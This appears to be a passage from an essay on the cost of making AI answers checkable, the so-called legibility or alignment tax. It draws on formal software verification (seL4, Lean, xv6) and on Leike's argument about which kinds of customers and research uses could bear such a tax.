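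Yet not needing a specification also saves a lot of work. In *Deductive Verification of Legacy Code*, Beckert, Bormer and Grahl call writing specifications, including the intermediate statements that guide a proof, the major bottleneck in verification. In the projects they cite, the specifications were between 3 and almost 11 times as long as the programs. Prover-verifier training needs only questions with known final answers, which are much easier to collect. The difficulty comes later, when the model faces a question with neither a specification nor a known answer.

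Software developers can sometimes use an existing program instead of writing a specification. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) has AI agents look for a faster version of a program and prove it equivalent to the original. The counterpart for a language model would be a question that can already be answered by a slow but trusted method. Some calculations fit this description, but overseers most need help with questions that lack such a method.

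### Scarce experts and computing for sale

Few people had the skills to write seL4's proof, so spending more money could not have finished it much sooner. A company that wants more justifications from a model can buy more computing. With enough hardware, the model can make 16 attempts in parallel in little more time than one takes, so the tax adds cost but not much delay.

Computing can also be cheap compared with experts. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes using AI agents to translate research papers in economics and computation into Lean. At list prices, the tokens would have cost about $16,400, or about as much as three weeks of an expert's time at $300,000 a year.

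However, the saving doesn't extend to all the work. Lean had checked the translated results, but people had barely begun to confirm that the Lean statements matched the papers and added no extra assumptions. The project calls this confirmation the "expensive" part. Similarly, a person overseeing a model's answers would still have to decide whether the model had answered the right question.

The cost of computing also recurs with every answer, whereas a proof is a one-time cost. A $1 million proof of a program that runs a billion times costs a tenth of a cent per run. If an answer costs 1 cent and the tax is 300%, a billion answers cost an extra $30 million. That amount falls as computing gets cheaper but grows with the number of answers.

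### Justifying a solution after the fact

Having a translator rewrite a finished solution resembles proving existing code correct, which software engineers have often found much harder than proving code they could change. About half the changes seL4's developers made during the first proof served only to make the proof easier. The proof about the C code led to another 54 such changes to the code. Klein and colleagues consider the freedom to change the code essential to finishing on time. Verisoft's successor tried to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, but abandoned the attempt and demonstrated some of its techniques on a small, idealized system instead.

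Beckert and colleagues describe a small example from an electronic voting system. To report the result, the server puts each candidate's total into a line of text and converts the text into bytes. This step plays no part in counting votes, but it makes a proof extremely difficult because text is hard to reason about with the tools. A model's solution could contain a similar roundabout step that is correct but awkward to justify.

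They suggest that when a system needs a complete proof, rewriting it from scratch may take less effort than verifying the old code. They think this is rarely the best choice in practice, because the new code may be slower and the team loses its knowledge of the old code and users' trust in it. Those objections hardly apply to a solution a model has just written. A translator could keep the answer and look for a derivation that is easier to check. Kim and Lee ruled this out by instructing their translator to use exactly the same reasoning as the solver, so nobody knows how much it would help.

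Recent results suggest that AI has made it much easier to prove finished work correct. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture was formalized in Lean a day after the company's models found it, and two researchers with AI agents verified the xv6 kernel, which wasn't designed to be verified. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the best agent did almost as well when it had to prove existing code correct as when it could write the code itself.

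The mathematical results may be more encouraging than is typical. A written proof is already a justification, so the translator only has to express it in another form and fill in gaps. If a model reaches the right answer by a lucky guess or a rule of thumb, its text contains no sound argument to translate. The translator must then find one itself, which could be as hard as solving the problem.

### Who can afford the tax?

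Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. His example in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The rivals were more widely adopted, although he acknowledges the products differed in other ways too. Every estimate above for recovering the lost accuracy is far more than 10%.

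His argument applies to customers who gain nothing from being able to check an answer. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and acting on a wrong one costs *c* dollars. A model that is right 80% of the time, with no verifier, is worth 0.8 − 0.2*c* per question. A model that is right 60% of the time, with a verifier that makes no mistakes, is worth 0.6, because the user never acts on a wrong answer. The checkable model is worth more once *c* is above $1. If the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the threshold rises to about $2.17. A customer who needs the dose of a drug might therefore choose the checkable model, though one who wants help with a birthday poem would choose the more accurate one.

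Rules could also create a market for checkable models. Leike says companies can't afford large taxes unless somebody enforces the same standards on all of them. Software has had such a market for decades. seL4 cost about a third as much per line as the industry expects to spend on a demanding security certification, so a buyer who must have that level of assurance saves money by choosing the verified kernel.

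AI systems that do alignment research don't have to compete for customers, so Leike thinks they could bear a much higher tax. Suppose the alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development cost without any tax. With a tax of *T*, it costs 1% × (1 + *T*):

| Tax | Cost of alignment work, relative to development |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 300% | 4% |
| 1,000% | 11% |
| 1,500% | 16% |
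| 10,000% | 101% |

The 1,000% row is Leike's example. The highest estimate from Kim and Lee's results, 1,500%, would add only 15% of the development cost.

Leike adds the condition that the tax must not be much higher for the next generation of models than for the current one, because otherwise the taxes compound. If the tax started at 100% and grew tenfold with each generation, alignment work would cost 2% of development, then 11%, then 101%. Nobody has measured the legibility tax across generations. The two existing measurements used models of very different ability, but their methods differed too much to show whether the tax rises or falls.

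The condition matters less if researchers need to solve alignment only once, with a method that works for all later models. They can then afford the work if they can raise enough money in time to cover its total cost, including the tax. Leike thinks a tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable in that case.

All these budgets hold only if extra computing can recover the lost ability. In alignment research, ensuring that it can may be harder than paying for the computing. Few questions in the field have known answers, so developers have little with which to train a verifier or measure how often it is wrong. If the verifier accepts too many wrong answers, no amount of extra computing can restore the accuracy a model has lost.
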